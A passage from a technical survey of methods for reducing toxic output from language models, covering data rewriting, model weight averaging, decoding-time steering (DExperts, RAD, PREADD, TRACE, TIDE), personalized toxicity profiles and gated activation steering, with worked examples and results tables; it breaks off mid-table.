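One method prompts a language model to rewrite a passage without the toxicity, and runs a small model trained on hate speech alongside it. At each token, it compares the two models' probability distributions and lowers the scores of the tokens that the hate-speech model favors most. The more the two distributions differ, the more tokens it penalizes and the larger the penalty. It generates several rewrites at different temperatures, then keeps the one with the best weighted average of low toxicity and similarity in meaning to the original.

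The team then trained existing models further on the rewritten text. For GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2, toxicity probability on ToxiGen prompts fell from 42% to 18%, and expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.43 to 0.20. The same classifier, Detoxify, selected the rewrites and scored the results, so some of the improvement may reflect its errors.

Shao and colleagues argue that cleaning the data can reduce toxicity at its source, but this experiment does not test that. The models had already learned from ordinary web text, including toxic pages, and the rewritten text came from a collection of hate speech. The models may well have kept the ability to produce toxic text, as they did after DPO. A proper test would be to train one model from scratch on a rewritten corpus and another on the original, then try to make both produce toxic text.

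### Mixing models for different preferences

Training fits individual preferences less well, because a separate training run for every user would be expensive. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, train one model per objective instead, all from the same starting model, and average their weights in proportions chosen for the user. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of two such models, the mixture is

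θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂,

where λ is the first model's share. Changing λ requires no further training.

Suppose a model had only two weights, w₁ and w₂, both starting at 0. The brevity reward is 4 − (w₁ − 2)², and the friendliness reward is 4 − (w₂ − 2)². Training for brevity moves the weights to (2, 0), and training for friendliness moves them to (0, 2). The starting model scores 0 on both rewards, and each trained model scores 4 on the reward it was trained for and 0 on the other.

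| Share of the brevity model, λ | Mixed weights | Brevity reward | Friendliness reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | (1.5, 0.5) | 3.75 | 1.75 |
| 0.50 | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| 0.25 | (0.5, 1.5) | 1.75 | 3.75 |

The equal mixture keeps three quarters of each gain, rather than half, because the first steps toward an objective increase the reward more than the last ones.

Mixing works much worse if the objectives move the same weight in opposite directions. If training for thoroughness moved the weights to (−2, 0), an equal mixture with the brevity model would have weights (0, 0), the same as the starting model, so the user would get neither change.

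Rame and colleagues tested mixtures of LLaMA-7B models on news summaries, with one reward for completeness and another for factual accuracy. As in the example, the mixtures scored above the straight line between the two trained models' scores. Training a new model for each weighting of the rewards takes much more computation, and the mixtures came close to matching it, scoring slightly worse on one dataset and slightly better on another. The method requires the trained models to stay close to a shared starting point, so it does not work for models trained separately from scratch.

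In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to users' preferences. They defined three pairs of opposite preferences: explanations for a schoolchild or for a PhD student, concise or thorough answers, and a friendly or unfriendly tone. They used GPT-4's preference judgments to train one 7-billion-weight model for each of the six preferences. For each of the eight possible combinations, they then averaged the weights of the three matching models. The table gives each method's average win rate against the other five, judged by how well the responses fit the user's three preferences.

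| Method | Judged by GPT-4 | Judged by 24 crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44% | 42% |
| Reinforcement learning on general preferences | 44% | 47% |
| Preferences stated in the prompt, no training | 52% | 45% |
| Imitating preferred responses | 53% | 52% |
| Reinforcement learning on all eight combinations | 52% | 59% |
| Personalized soup | 55% | 55% |

GPT-4 ranked the soups first, but the crowdworkers preferred the single model trained on every combination. The soups' clearer advantage is that they are easy to extend. When Jang and colleagues added sassy and sarcastic tones, they trained only two more models, whereas the single model needed retraining on 16 combinations. With ten pairs of preferences, the soups would need 20 models, while the single model would have to cover 1,024 combinations. The weak result for prompting probably applies more to small models from 2023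 than to prompting today, since the newer models that Fradkin and colleagues tested followed style instructions well.

When GPT-4 judged general helpfulness instead of fit to the user, ordinary training on general preferences did best, and the soups only roughly matched the original model.

Each of these users chose one option from each pair, so no soup combined directly opposed models. But developers can want some objectives that conflict. Fu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability*, scored responses from the small model Phi-2 for helpfulness and harmlessness, and found correlations between the two scores of −0.51 and −0.61 on two datasets. When they trained Phi-2 on the preferred responses in one of these datasets, its harmlessness score rose from −0.54 to −0.15, but its helpfulness score fell from 1.66 to 0.87. Mixing models lets a user choose a balance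 between the two objectives, but it doesn't remove the conflict.

### The cost of an adapter for each user

Both soup projects saved memory by training adapters rather than whole models. An adapter stores only the change to the weights, in compressed form. LoRA, the common kind, represents the change to a large matrix as the product of two thin ones. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, but storing its change as a 4,096 by 8 matrix and an 8 by 4,096 matrix takes only 65,536 numbers.

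For a model with 64 such matrices, an adapter would contain about 4.2 million numbers, or 8.4 megabytes at two bytes each. Adapters for a million users would take 8.4 terabytes. A steering vector for the same model has 4,096 numbers, so a million of them would take about 8 gigabytes. A soup needs even less storage per user, because everyone shares the same few adapters and the service stores only each person's proportions.

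A big company can afford even the larger figure. Training personal adapters is probably the harder problem, since each one needs enough evidence about its user and must be retrained whenever the company replaces the underlying model. A server also has to load the right adapter, or mix the shared ones, for each request.

### One model that follows stated values

Another way to serve many users is to train a single model to obey numerical settings. CTRL did this with codes for the source of a text. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, did it with attributes such as quality, humor and toxicity, each on a scale from 0 to 9. They used a dataset of conversations in which people had rated these attributes, and trained in four steps:

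1. Train a model to predict the ratings from a prompt and its response.
2. Use it to rate the responses in other datasets.
3. Train a language model to produce each response, given the prompt and the ratings.
4. Generate new responses with quality set to 9, rate them, and train again on the results.

The model learns from bad responses as well as good ones because the ratings distinguish them. In a test scored by GPT-4, adding the ratings raised the model's score from 80% to 96% of ChatGPT 3.5's.

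Raising the toxicity setting made the output more toxic, but only slightly. On 100 prompts written by people to provoke harmful output, the average Perspective score was 0.063 at setting 0, 0.086 at 3, 0.096 at 6 and 0.104 at 9. Even the highest setting therefore produced mostly non-toxic text, and the lowest scored only slightly below ChatGPT 3.5, at 0.066. The humor setting had a more abrupt effect. When asked for a joke, the model replied that it knew none at settings up to 6, but told one at 9. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that users could request toxic text on purpose, and suggest restricting which settings users can change.

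*HelpSteer2* (2024) suggests that this imprecision probably arises because the original training does not explicitly force responses to match the requested values. The paper's revised version of the method samples several responses and trains the model toward those that best fit the request. SteerLM's training also has no penalty for moving away from the original model. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that its own version of SteerLM moved far from the starting model and reached a very high perplexity. That version differed from the original SteerLM in several respects, so the result only suggests what can happen without such a penalty.

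Another weakness is that the settings are part of the prompt, where other text can compete with them. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a model that drifts into the style of Reddit after a few Reddit-like sentences. They trained a model with 3 billion weights from scratch, with a separate control input that specifies which of 844 features of meaning the next stretch of text should have or avoid. The model uses this input when predicting each token, but nothing in the text can alter it.

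The resulting model was easier to steer than Pythia, an open model of similar size, and no less fluent. Steering was about as strong as with Qwen2.5-3B, which had over 20 times as much training data, and prompts designed to counteract the steering weakened it much less. A developer can also describe a new attribute in one sentence, and the system translates it into features. This translation is imprecise. On unfamiliar attributes, its choice of features had a cosine similarity of 0.41 to the choice fitted from labelled examples, where 1 would be a perfect match. The method requires pretraining a new model, so it cannot be added to an existing one.

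## Reducing toxicity while the model chooses its words

Unlike training, control during decoding lets a developer choose a different steering strength for each request. But it requires extra computation at every token and has to evaluate an unfinished response.

### DExperts

DExperts, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, relies on two extra language models. They trained one further on non-toxic comments and the other on toxic comments. At each step, all three models score every token in the vocabulary. If z is the original model's score for a token, z₊ the non-toxic model's and z₋ the toxic model's, the token's new score is

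z′ = z + α(z₊ − z₋),

where α is the steering strength. The softmax then turns the new scores into probabilities as usual. A word such as "and" gets similar scores from both extra models, so its own score hardly changes. An insult loses ground because the toxic model scores it much higher.

Suppose only three tokens are possible, an insult and two harmless words. Their original scores are 2, 1 and 0, and the extra models differ only in how they score the insult.

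| Token | Original score | z₊ − z₋ | Probability at strength 0 | At strength 1 | At strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 2 | −2 | 0.665 | 0.212 | 0.035 |
| Harmless, first | 1 | 0 | 0.245 | 0.576 | 0.705 |
| Harmless, second | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.212 | 0.259 |

This applies the earlier formula for the target distribution to one token at a time. The reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the token's probability under the non-toxic model to its probability under the toxic one.

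The two extra models have to run at every token. Deng and Raffel estimate that a pair as large as GPT-2 Large triples the computation when the model being steered is also GPT-2 Large, but adds only 2% for LLaMA 65B, which has 65 billion weights. The pair would also have to use the same vocabulary as the model being steered, because the rule adds the scores token by token.

### Scoring each candidate token

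Deng and Raffel's method, reward-augmented decoding (RAD), needs only one extra model, a reward model that rates a text from 0 to 1, with higher numbers for less toxic text. At each step, RAD takes the k most likely next tokens, appends each one separately to the text so far, and uses the reward model to rate the k results. It then adds β times each token's reward to that token's original score, where β is the steering strength, and samples only from these k tokens.

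The strengths look large because the rewards of neighboring candidates differ so little. At strength 100, a reward 0.01 higher multiplies a token's odds against another by e (about 2.7), and a reward 0.05 higher multiplies them by 148.

RAD has to score unfinished text, whereas an ordinary toxicity classifier learns from complete comments. Deng and Raffel therefore trained its reward model, GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters), on two million human-labelled comments. It learned to predict a whole comment's label from every opening stretch of that comment, with longer stretches counting more. The reward model reads text strictly from left to right, so it can store its computations for earlier tokens and process only the new token for each candidate. With 20 candidates per step (k = 20), RAD multiplies the computation by 3.4 for GPT-2 Large and by 1.03 for LLaMA 65B.

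The table gives their 2023 results for GPT-2 Large on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, where RAD used k = 20. PPO and Quark are training methods. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm, and Quark trains a model to respond to a special token that stands for high reward. The last column gives the number of distinct word pairs relative to text length, so a low value indicates repetition.

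| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unsteered | 0.384 | 25.7% | 11.31 | 0.85 |
| PPLM | 0.376 | 24.0% | 32.58 | 0.86 |
| DExperts | 0.201 | 2.1% | 32.41 | 0.84 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.27 | 0.80 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.47 | 0.80 |
| RAD, strength 10 | 0.265 | 7.6% | 12.54 | 0.81 |
| RAD, strength 100 | 0.148 | 0.5% | 13.70 | 0.81 |
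| RAD, strength 300 | 0.099 | 0.1% | 19.97 | 0.76 |

RAD clearly reduced measured toxicity with little increase in perplexity, at least up to strength 100. Its lead over the other methods is harder to judge because the toxicity scores for PPO and Quark and the perplexity for DExperts are older figures. In the 2021 results, DExperts' perplexity was only about a quarter higher than that of unsteered GPT-2.

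RAD chooses only among the most likely tokens, which by itself also lowers perplexity because it rules out surprising words. When Deng and Raffel widened the choice from 20 tokens to 50, perplexity at strength 10 rose from 12.54 to 16.86, a bigger change than they got by raising the strength from 10 to 100.

The reward model also worked on larger models, though less well. On LLaMA 65B, strength 100 reduced the toxicity probability from 21.5% to 8.1%. Even at strength 500 it was still 1.9%, while perplexity rose from 10.42 to 28.64 and the text became noticeably more repetitive. Deng and Raffel suspect that the difference in vocabulary caused this. LLaMA splits words into tokens differently from GPT-2, so the reward model receives sequences unlike those it was trained on. They recommend using a small reward model from the same family as the model being steered.

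### Contrasting two prompts

Both methods require labelled comments and at least one extra model. Pei, Yang and Klein (2023), in *PREADD*, get the contrast from a single model by running it on two prompts. One is the user's prompt. The other is the same prompt after a prefix announcing that the text to follow is threatening, obscene or full of stereotypes. For each token, the difference

d = log P(token | prefix and prompt) − log P(token | prompt)

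measures how much the prefix encourages that token. PREADD adds αd to the token's log-probability. A strength of 1 is the same as using the prefix normally, and a strength of 2 exaggerates its effect. To reduce toxicity, Pei and colleagues set the strength to −1. If the prefix doubles a token's probability, PREADD then halves it, before rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1.

PREADD gives a prompt an adjustable strength, which instructions normally lack, and the strength can be negative. Negative strength helped with OPT-6.7B, a base model not trained to follow instructions. On the 1,000 most toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, the model's continuations had an average Perspective toxicity score of 0.375. Adding a prefix that told it not to write toxic text raised the score to 0.441, presumably because the model continued the topic and ignored the "not". PREADD with a negative strength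 lowered the score to 0.299. A small classifier that adjusted each token's probability lowered it only to 0.355, despite being trained on nearly all of the dataset's labels.

Pei and colleagues also asked people to judge 400 continuations from each version of the model on these prompts.

| Judged by people | Unsteered | PREADD |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 56.0% | 43.8% |
| Fluent | 61.5% | 56.5% |
| Relevant to the prompt | 55.5% | 60.0% |

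Sampling chance is unlikely to explain the large drop in toxicity, but it could explain the small changes in fluency and relevance. Human judgments are better evidence than an automatic score, but they show only a modest effect, since more than two in five continuations were still toxic. Strengths beyond about 2.5 in either direction tended to produce nonsense, because multiplying the difference can give a high score to a token that makes no sense in either context.

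PREADD needs no training, but the full model has to process two prompts at every token, and the method depends on the wording of the prefix. The result for the plain instruction is less relevant to current chat models, which are trained to follow instructions.

### Looking ahead to the rest of the response

A harmless token can still lead toward an insult. Ideally, a method would weight each token by the chance that the finished response will be non-toxic, but this requires summing over every possible continuation, and their number grows exponentially with length. RAD trains a model to estimate this chance. Other methods sample some continuations, which is slow. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, replace the language model with a much simpler one for this calculation only, so that they can compute the sum exactly.

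The simpler model is a hidden Markov model. At each token it occupies one of a fixed number of hidden states, and the state alone determines the probabilities of the token it emits and of the state that comes next. It would write poor text, but Weng and colleagues train it on millions of samples from the language model so that it roughly predicts where a text is going. The classifier is equally simple. It gives each vocabulary entry a weight between 0 and 1, and the score of a whole text is the product of its tokens' weights. TRACE then sets

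new probability of a token ∝ original probability × expected score of the finished text,

where the hidden Markov model supplies the expectation. Because both parts are so simple, TRACE can work backward from the end of the response, computing the expected score of everything still to come for each hidden state. It does this once and stores the results.

For example, suppose the next word is "you" with probability 0.6 or "we" with probability 0.4, and two more words follow. An insult has weight 0.1, and every other word has weight 1. After "you", the hidden Markov model assigns each of the two later words a 0.5 probability of being an insult. The expected weight per word is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55, so the expected score for both words is 0.55², or about 0.30. After "we", the model assigns insults zero probability, so the expected score is 1. The new probability of "you" is 0.6 × 0.30 /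 (0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 1), or about 0.31. The method makes "you" less likely because insults often follow it, although the word itself is inoffensive.

On GPT-2 Large, TRACE reduced the toxicity probability from 25.4% to 2.6%, while perplexity rose from 25.57 to 27.51. A stronger setting lowered the toxicity probability to 1.6% but raised perplexity to 29.83. On the newer Gemma-2B, the toxicity probability fell from 23% to 2% and perplexity rose from 15.75 to 17.68. Generation took about 1.1 times as long as without steering. Once the hidden Markov model is built, adding an attribute requires only fitting new token weights, which takes about ten seconds.

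Weng and colleagues call these the best results to date, but their table uses the 2021 figure for DExperts, a toxicity probability of 12.8%. When Deng and Raffel rescored DExperts, they got 2.1%, slightly below TRACE's ordinary setting. The table also omits RAD. A fairer comparison is with DPO, which Weng and colleagues trained themselves. On Gemma-2B, DPO had a toxicity probability of 6% and produced more repetitive text than TRACE, with a distinct word-pair score of 0.74 against 0.86. They treat DPO's low perplexity as a sign of unnatural text, but DPO scored slightly higher than TRACE on fluency, 3.94 against 3.72, when they used a language model as the judge.

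The main weakness of TRACE is its classifier, which multiplies separate weights for each word. It cannot detect contempt expressed in polite words, and it will penalize a slur even in a sentence that condemns the slur. Weng and colleagues found that neural classifiers predicted toxicity more accurately, but argue that exact lookahead more than makes up for the difference. Their toxicity scores support this, but those scores come from Perspective, which also tends to miss polite hostility.

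### Adjusting the prompt's numbers without training

In February 2026, Saglam and Kalogerias introduced TIDE in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*. TIDE changes the embeddings of the prompt, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens in the model, and leaves the way the model chooses tokens unchanged. It generates a continuation, scores its toxicity with a classifier, and then searches for a small change to the embeddings that lowers the score.

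PPLM found such a direction from its classifier's gradient. TIDE uses only the scores, so the classifier can be a service whose workings nobody outside can see. It adds random noise to the embeddings, generates a new continuation, and checks whether toxicity went up or down. If X is the matrix of embeddings, Φ(X) the toxicity of the resulting continuation, U₁ to U_N random matrices and μ the size of the noise, the estimated gradient is

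g = (1/N) × the sum over i of [(Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) / μ] × Uᵢ.

Noise that raised toxicity pulls g toward itself, and noise that lowered toxicity pushes g away. TIDE takes a step of fixed length in the direction −g and repeats until the score falls below 0.5. A limit on the angle between the new and old embeddings keeps the prompt close to its original meaning. The changes are so small that each altered embedding is still closest to its original token, so the prompt would read the same.

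Saglam and Kalogerias tested TIDE on 1,199 challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, generating three continuations of each at a low temperature of 0.1. The figures are for GPT-2 Large and are not comparable with the earlier ones, because those were based on 25 continuations per prompt.

| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.591 | 63.9% | 4.13 |
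| DExperts | 0.527 | 56.2% | 4.18 |
| RAD, strength 75 | 0.159 | 6.6% | 6.25 |
| RAD, strength 100 | 0.134 | 4.6% | 7.21 |
| TIDE | 0.156 | 0.3% | 5.53 |

TIDE's 0.3% toxicity probability is less impressive than it looks, because TIDE searches until the Perspective score drops below 0.5, and the metric counts scores above 0.5 from the same tool. RAD generates text without access to those scores. Average maximum toxicity is a fairer comparison, and by that measure TIDE matches RAD at strength 75, with somewhat lower perplexity. Saglam and Kalogerias also scored the output with Detoxify and still found lower toxicity than the other methods at similar perplexity, so the gain is not only an artifact of one classifier.

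DExperts probably did poorly because of the low temperature. In the example with three tokens, a strength of 0.4 lowers the insult's score from 2 to 1.2, just above the best harmless word's score of 1. At temperature 1, the insult's probability falls to 47%. At temperature 0.1, which magnifies every gap in score tenfold, it is still 88%. When the model nearly always picks the highest-scoring token, steering has little effect unless it changes which token scores highest. Saglam and Kalogerias give this explanation for another decoding method that failed in their tests.

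TIDE is slow. For Llama 3.1 8B, each step requires 16 noisy continuations as well as the original. The search averaged at most about three steps and took up to 9 seconds, compared with about 1 second for RAD. At ordinary temperatures it needs even more continuations, because random differences between samples hide the effect of the noise. A simpler way to use dozens of continuations would be to sample them at a higher temperature, score them and keep a harmless one. Saglam and Kalogerias do not list this method among their comparisons.

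### Why raters disagree

All of these methods use one definition of toxicity for everyone. Slanina (2026), in *Value-Aware Post-Decoding Reranking for Training-Free Personalisation of LLM Outputs*, points out that raters often disagree about whether a text is toxic, that the disagreement follows demographic and identity lines, and that training on majority votes hides it. Suppose ten people read a coarse joke and four find it toxic. A majority vote would label the joke non-toxic. A classifier trained on the share of votes would give it 0.4, which is more informative, but a developer still couldn't tell from that score whether a particular user would find the joke toxic.

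Better labelling can reduce the disagreement that comes from carelessness or an unfamiliar dialect, but the rest comes from real differences in what people find objectionable. For example, one reader doesn't mind swearing but objects to any generalization about a religion, while another reacts the opposite way.

The same response can be safe for one person and risky for another, depending on their background or condition. In *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark based on this observation, with 14,000 scenarios in seven sensitive domains. Six leading models got significantly better safety scores when they had information about the user.

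### Sensitivity profiles from PRISM

In June 2026, several bachelor's students at Delft University of Technology completed theses on toxicity limits for individual users, as part of one project on personalization without training. They used PRISM because it links each rating to the person who gave it.

Four of the theses build a profile in the same way. If a user gave response i a rating rᵢ out of 100, the response gets a dislike weight dᵢ = 1 − rᵢ/100. The user's sensitivity to an attribute, such as insults, is the average Perspective score of the responses they rated, weighted by dislike:

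sensitivity = (d₁p₁ + d₂p₂ + …) / (d₁ + d₂ + …),

where pᵢ is the response's score for that attribute. For example, a user rates three responses 20, 60 and 90, and their insult scores are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05. The dislike weights are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, so the sensitivity is (0.24 + 0.04 + 0.005) / 1.3, or 0.22. The same calculation for toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attacks, profanity and threats completes the profile.

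The formula is seriously flawed because a user who saw only responses with an insult score of 0.30 gets a sensitivity of 0.30 whether they loved or hated those responses. Slanina acknowledges that the profile mostly reflects how much toxic text a user happened to see, with a small but real contribution from their reactions. Coroi (2026), in *Personalised Classifier-Guided Decoding*, also interprets the number in two opposite ways. A high value for one attribute makes the steering suppress that attribute more, but in one version of the method, a high average across attributes marks the user as tolerant and switches steering off.

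The theses differ in where they apply the profile:

- Florea (2026), in *Personalized Pre-Decoding Alignment for Training-Free Toxicity Reduction*, puts a safety instruction and three worked examples before the user's prompt, choosing the examples to match the attribute to which the user seems most sensitive.
- Trache (2026), in *STEER-Away*, applies the DExperts rule with a single model. The model runs once with the normal prompt, once with instructions to be respectful and once with instructions to be abusive, and the difference between the last two steers the first.
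- Coroi has Detoxify score the 20 likeliest tokens at each step and penalizes each one according to the user's profile.
- Slanina generates eight complete responses and picks one for the user, either with a simple formula based on Detoxify scores or with a language model as judge.

*Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs* (Diaconescu, 2026), from the same Delft project, also uses the model's activations to set limits for individual users. *Inference-Time Personalized Safety Control via Paired Difference-in-Means Intervention* describes a similar way to suppress content that a particular user does not want.

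The four theses measure success by a toxicity distance. For each prompt, they average the absolute differences between the six Perspective scores of the new response and those of the response the PRISM participant had preferred. They also test general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question.

| Method | Reduction in toxicity distance | MMLU, unsteered | MMLU, steered |
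|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 63.6% | 29.7% |
| Examples in the prompt, Qwen 2.5 7B | 31% | 72.4% | 70.4% |
| Two contrasting instructions, Llama 3.1 8B | 12.65% | 70.6% | 70.2% |
| Penalty on each token, Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 66.1% | 65.7% |
| Choice among eight responses by formula, Llama 3.1 8B | 23% to 28% | 65.3% | 54% to 57% |

The reductions are not strictly comparable because the theses used different prompts and settings. The difference in knowledge scores is clearer, since both methods that act during decoding kept nearly all of the model's accuracy, while the examples in the prompt left Llama barely above the 25% it would get by guessing. The safety examples probably interfered with answering exam questions. Slanina attributes most of the loss in the last row to random sampling, which a developer needs to get eight different responses.

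Trache's 12.65% improvement is an average at the highest strength tested, 2.2. At a strength of 0.25, steering increased the distance by 8.65%. Trache suggests that a weak signal cannot overcome the model's default behavior, which would explain why weak steering did not help, but not why it made the result worse. The improvement came entirely from users aged 45 and over. For younger groups, the distance stayed about the same or grew slightly, but the groups were too uneven in size to support a firm conclusion about age.

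### How personal the effect is

Most of the responses that PRISM's participants preferred had very low toxicity scores, so a method can reduce the toxicity distance for most people by making every response blander, without adapting to anyone. Slanina found that all four ways of choosing made responses too bland. One participant asked how supporters of an abortion ban justify its effects on poor women and preferred a direct answer with a toxicity score of 0.24, but the formula selected a vague one that scored 0.02.

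The better test is to replace a user's profile with someone else's. In Slanina's experiment, other people's profiles reduced the average distance just as much as the user's own. There was a difference on a measure designed to be more sensitive. Users got a response more toxic than the one they had preferred in 41.2% of the relevant cases with their own profile, and in 44.5% with a random profile. Coroi checked whether steering reduced the attributes that mattered most to each user. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the median was 0.845 for the user's own profile and 0.765 for a random user's. In Florea's results, the safety instruction alone accounted for 41 of the 51 percentage points of improvement on Llama.

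So there is a personal effect, but it is small compared with the general one, as it was for UPSHIFT's steering vectors. This may be due more to the data than to the methods. PRISM's participants judged responses mainly for general quality, and Coroi reports that the typical difference in toxicity between a response someone accepted and one they rejected was about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the four theses, nobody was asked whether they preferred the steered responses. It would be a much fairer test to ask users directly what offends them and then have them judge responses to provocative prompts.

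### Personal limits and a common floor

The argument for personal limits is that users have different needs. Florea contrasts a crime novelist, who needs descriptions of violence but does not want ethnic slurs, with a teacher, who wants neither violence nor swearing in front of a class. Any single setting is too strict for the novelist or too loose for the teacher. A strict common limit also does the most harm to people whose ordinary speech the classifier mislabels, such as speakers of African American English. Trache adds that a patient may have to describe symptoms in explicit terms.

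However, abuse often targets people other than the user who tolerates it. A user who doesn't object to insults about immigrants can ask for a page of them and post it where immigrants will read it. Florea warns that a system which learns from such a user will correct hateful language less, and therefore recommends following personal preferences within general safety limits. Slanina notes that an operator could reverse the same technique to make output more toxic, and that showing people only what already suits them may narrow the views they encounter.

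These arguments are compatible if users can tighten a common limit but not loosen it. For each attribute, a service could apply the stricter of the user's limit and the common one. Suppose the common limits on Perspective-style scores are 0.2 for threats and 0.9 for profanity, and a user chooses 0.6 for both. The service would apply 0.2 to threats and 0.6 to profanity.

Someone still has to set the floor, and raters will disagree about that too. The classifier's mistakes also matter more at the floor, because no user can opt out of them. That is a reason to limit the floor to threats and attacks on people's identity, rather than rudeness in general, and to enforce it with something better than a single score.

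Asking users for their limits would also be safer than inferring them. A profile like those in the Delft theses can be wrong about users without their knowledge, and it records which kinds of abuse affect them most. Slanina argues that a deployed service would have to treat such profiles as sensitive personal data under European law and let users inspect and delete them.

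## Reducing toxicity by editing activations only where needed

Adding a steering vector takes much less computation than running extra models at every token, as DExperts does. But the vector normally changes every token the model writes, including those in text that was already harmless. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage by steering the small open model Gemma 2 2B away from toxicity while it followed ordinary instructions, which rarely lead to toxic responses and so left little for steering to improve. Perplexity rose from 23.0 to 41.2, and the text became more repetitive. Two language models acting as judges preferred the steered response to the unsteered one only 43% and 45% of the time.

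Several recent methods are meant to avoid this drawback by editing activations only when the text seems to be turning toxic, or only in the parts of the model that matter most for toxicity.

### Three ways to edit an activation

Most of these methods build on one of three edits, each computed from a set of toxic sentences and a set of non-toxic ones.

Like the preference vectors described earlier, the vector that contrastive activation addition (CAA) adds is the difference between the two sets' average activations. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) computes this difference from hundreds of contrasting pairs, which reduces noise, and adds it at every token after the prompt.

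Inference-time intervention (ITI) trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart, then pushes the activation at right angles to the classifier's boundary, the shortest way across it. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) used this method to make models more truthful, and other researchers later applied it to toxicity.

*End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces LinEAS, which multiplies each number in the activation by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. Suppose one of these numbers is 2, 4 and 6 for three toxic sentences, and 1, 2 and 3 for three non-toxic ones. Subtracting 2, the difference between the averages, gives 0, 2 and 4, which has the right average but twice the spread. Halving the toxic values matches the non-toxic ones exactly. Training finds the scale and shift by sorting both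 sets of values, pairing them in order and reducing the squared differences. It adjusts the scales and shifts for all layers together, because an edit in one layer changes what the later layers receive.

Rodríguez and colleagues compared these edits using only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. On the Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity prompts, adding CAA vectors at every layer cut the toxic share of Qwen-7B's responses from 25.2% to 9.3%, but its MMLU accuracy fell from 74.3% to 48.6%. On DeepSeek-7B, CAA cut toxicity to 0.3% only by making the text incoherent, with perplexity above 1,000 and MMLU accuracy at about the level of guessing. LinEAS reduced Qwen-7B's toxicity less, to 15.4%, but lowered its MMLU accuracy only to 73.6%.

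Reinforcement learning on the same sentences did better still, with 6.6% toxicity and 74.1% on MMLU, but it had an unfair advantage because the classifier that graded the responses also supplied the reward. Reinforcement learning also took 99 minutes, compared with about 9 minutes for LinEAS and 4 seconds for ITI.

No single edit works best on every model. In *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026), ITI reduced toxicity more than CAA on Gemma 2 2B. On Llama 3.1 8B, with the same kind of prompts, CAA meaningfully reduced toxicity while keeping perplexity below 1.5 times its original value, but ITI did not at any strength. Each test used only 100 prompts, but the results are a reason to prefer a way of limiting side effects that works with any of the three edits.

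### A gate for each token

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, introduce such a method, DSAS. It keeps the existing edit and adds a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the edit each token receives. To reduce toxicity, a developer follows these steps:

1. Collect 32 toxic sentences, 32 non-toxic sentences and a control set of 32 other non-toxic sentences, all from RealToxicityPrompts.
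2. Compute the edit for each layer from the toxic and non-toxic sets, using CAA, ITI or LinEAS.
3. Run the toxic and control sentences through the unmodified model, and average each sentence's activations over its tokens.
4. For each layer, train a logistic classifier to tell the toxic averages from the control averages.
5. During generation, apply the classifier to each token's activation and use the resulting probability as the gate.

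The classifier learns from whole sentences because nobody has labelled which words make them toxic. An activation contains far more numbers than there are training sentences, so a classifier could easily separate the two sets by chance. To reduce this risk, the team first compresses each average to the five combinations of numbers that vary most.

The control set contains examples of text the classifier should leave alone. For toxicity, these are more harmless text. The control set matters more when the target is narrow. For example, if the non-toxic set consisted only of refusals, a separate control set of ordinary sentences would train the gate to stay nearly closed on other subjects, so that the model would not refuse everything.

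If t is a token's original activation, T(t) the fully edited one and h the gate, the new activation is

t′ = (1 − h) × t + h × T(t).

Suppose an activation has two numbers and CAA adds the vector (−4, 1). The gate is 0.05 for a harmless token and 0.9 for a toxic one.

| Token | Original | Fully edited | Gate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | (1, 2) | (−3, 3) | 0.05 | (0.8, 2.05) |
| Toxic | (3, 2) | (−1, 3) | 0.9 | (−0.6, 2.9) |

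The harmless token receives 5% of the ordinary edit and the toxic token receives 90%. Doubling the steering strength raises these to 10% and 180%, which edits the toxic token much more strongly but still barely changes the harmless one.

DSAS worked best at strengths above 1. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues suggest that this is because the original edits come from sentence averages, which mix a few toxic words with many harmless ones, so the edits are too small for the most toxic words. In Gemma 2 2B, the tokens that the gate rated clearly toxic were on average 2.84 times as far from the clearly harmless tokens as the toxic sentence averages were from the non-toxic ones.

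The gate adds little computation. Compared with CAA alone, it slowed generation by between 2% and 6%.

### Results under a common budget

A method can always lower toxicity by intervening more strongly, so the team tried many strengths and compared the lowest toxicity each method reached with at most a 5% increase in perplexity on Wikipedia sentences and at most a 3% fall in MMLU accuracy. Toxicity here means the percentage of responses to the Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity prompts that an open classifier flagged as toxic.

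| Edit | Qwen 2.5 1.5B, no gate | With gate | Gemma 2 2B, no gate | With gate | Qwen 2.5 7B, no gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.50 | – | 18.53 | – | 29.39 | – |
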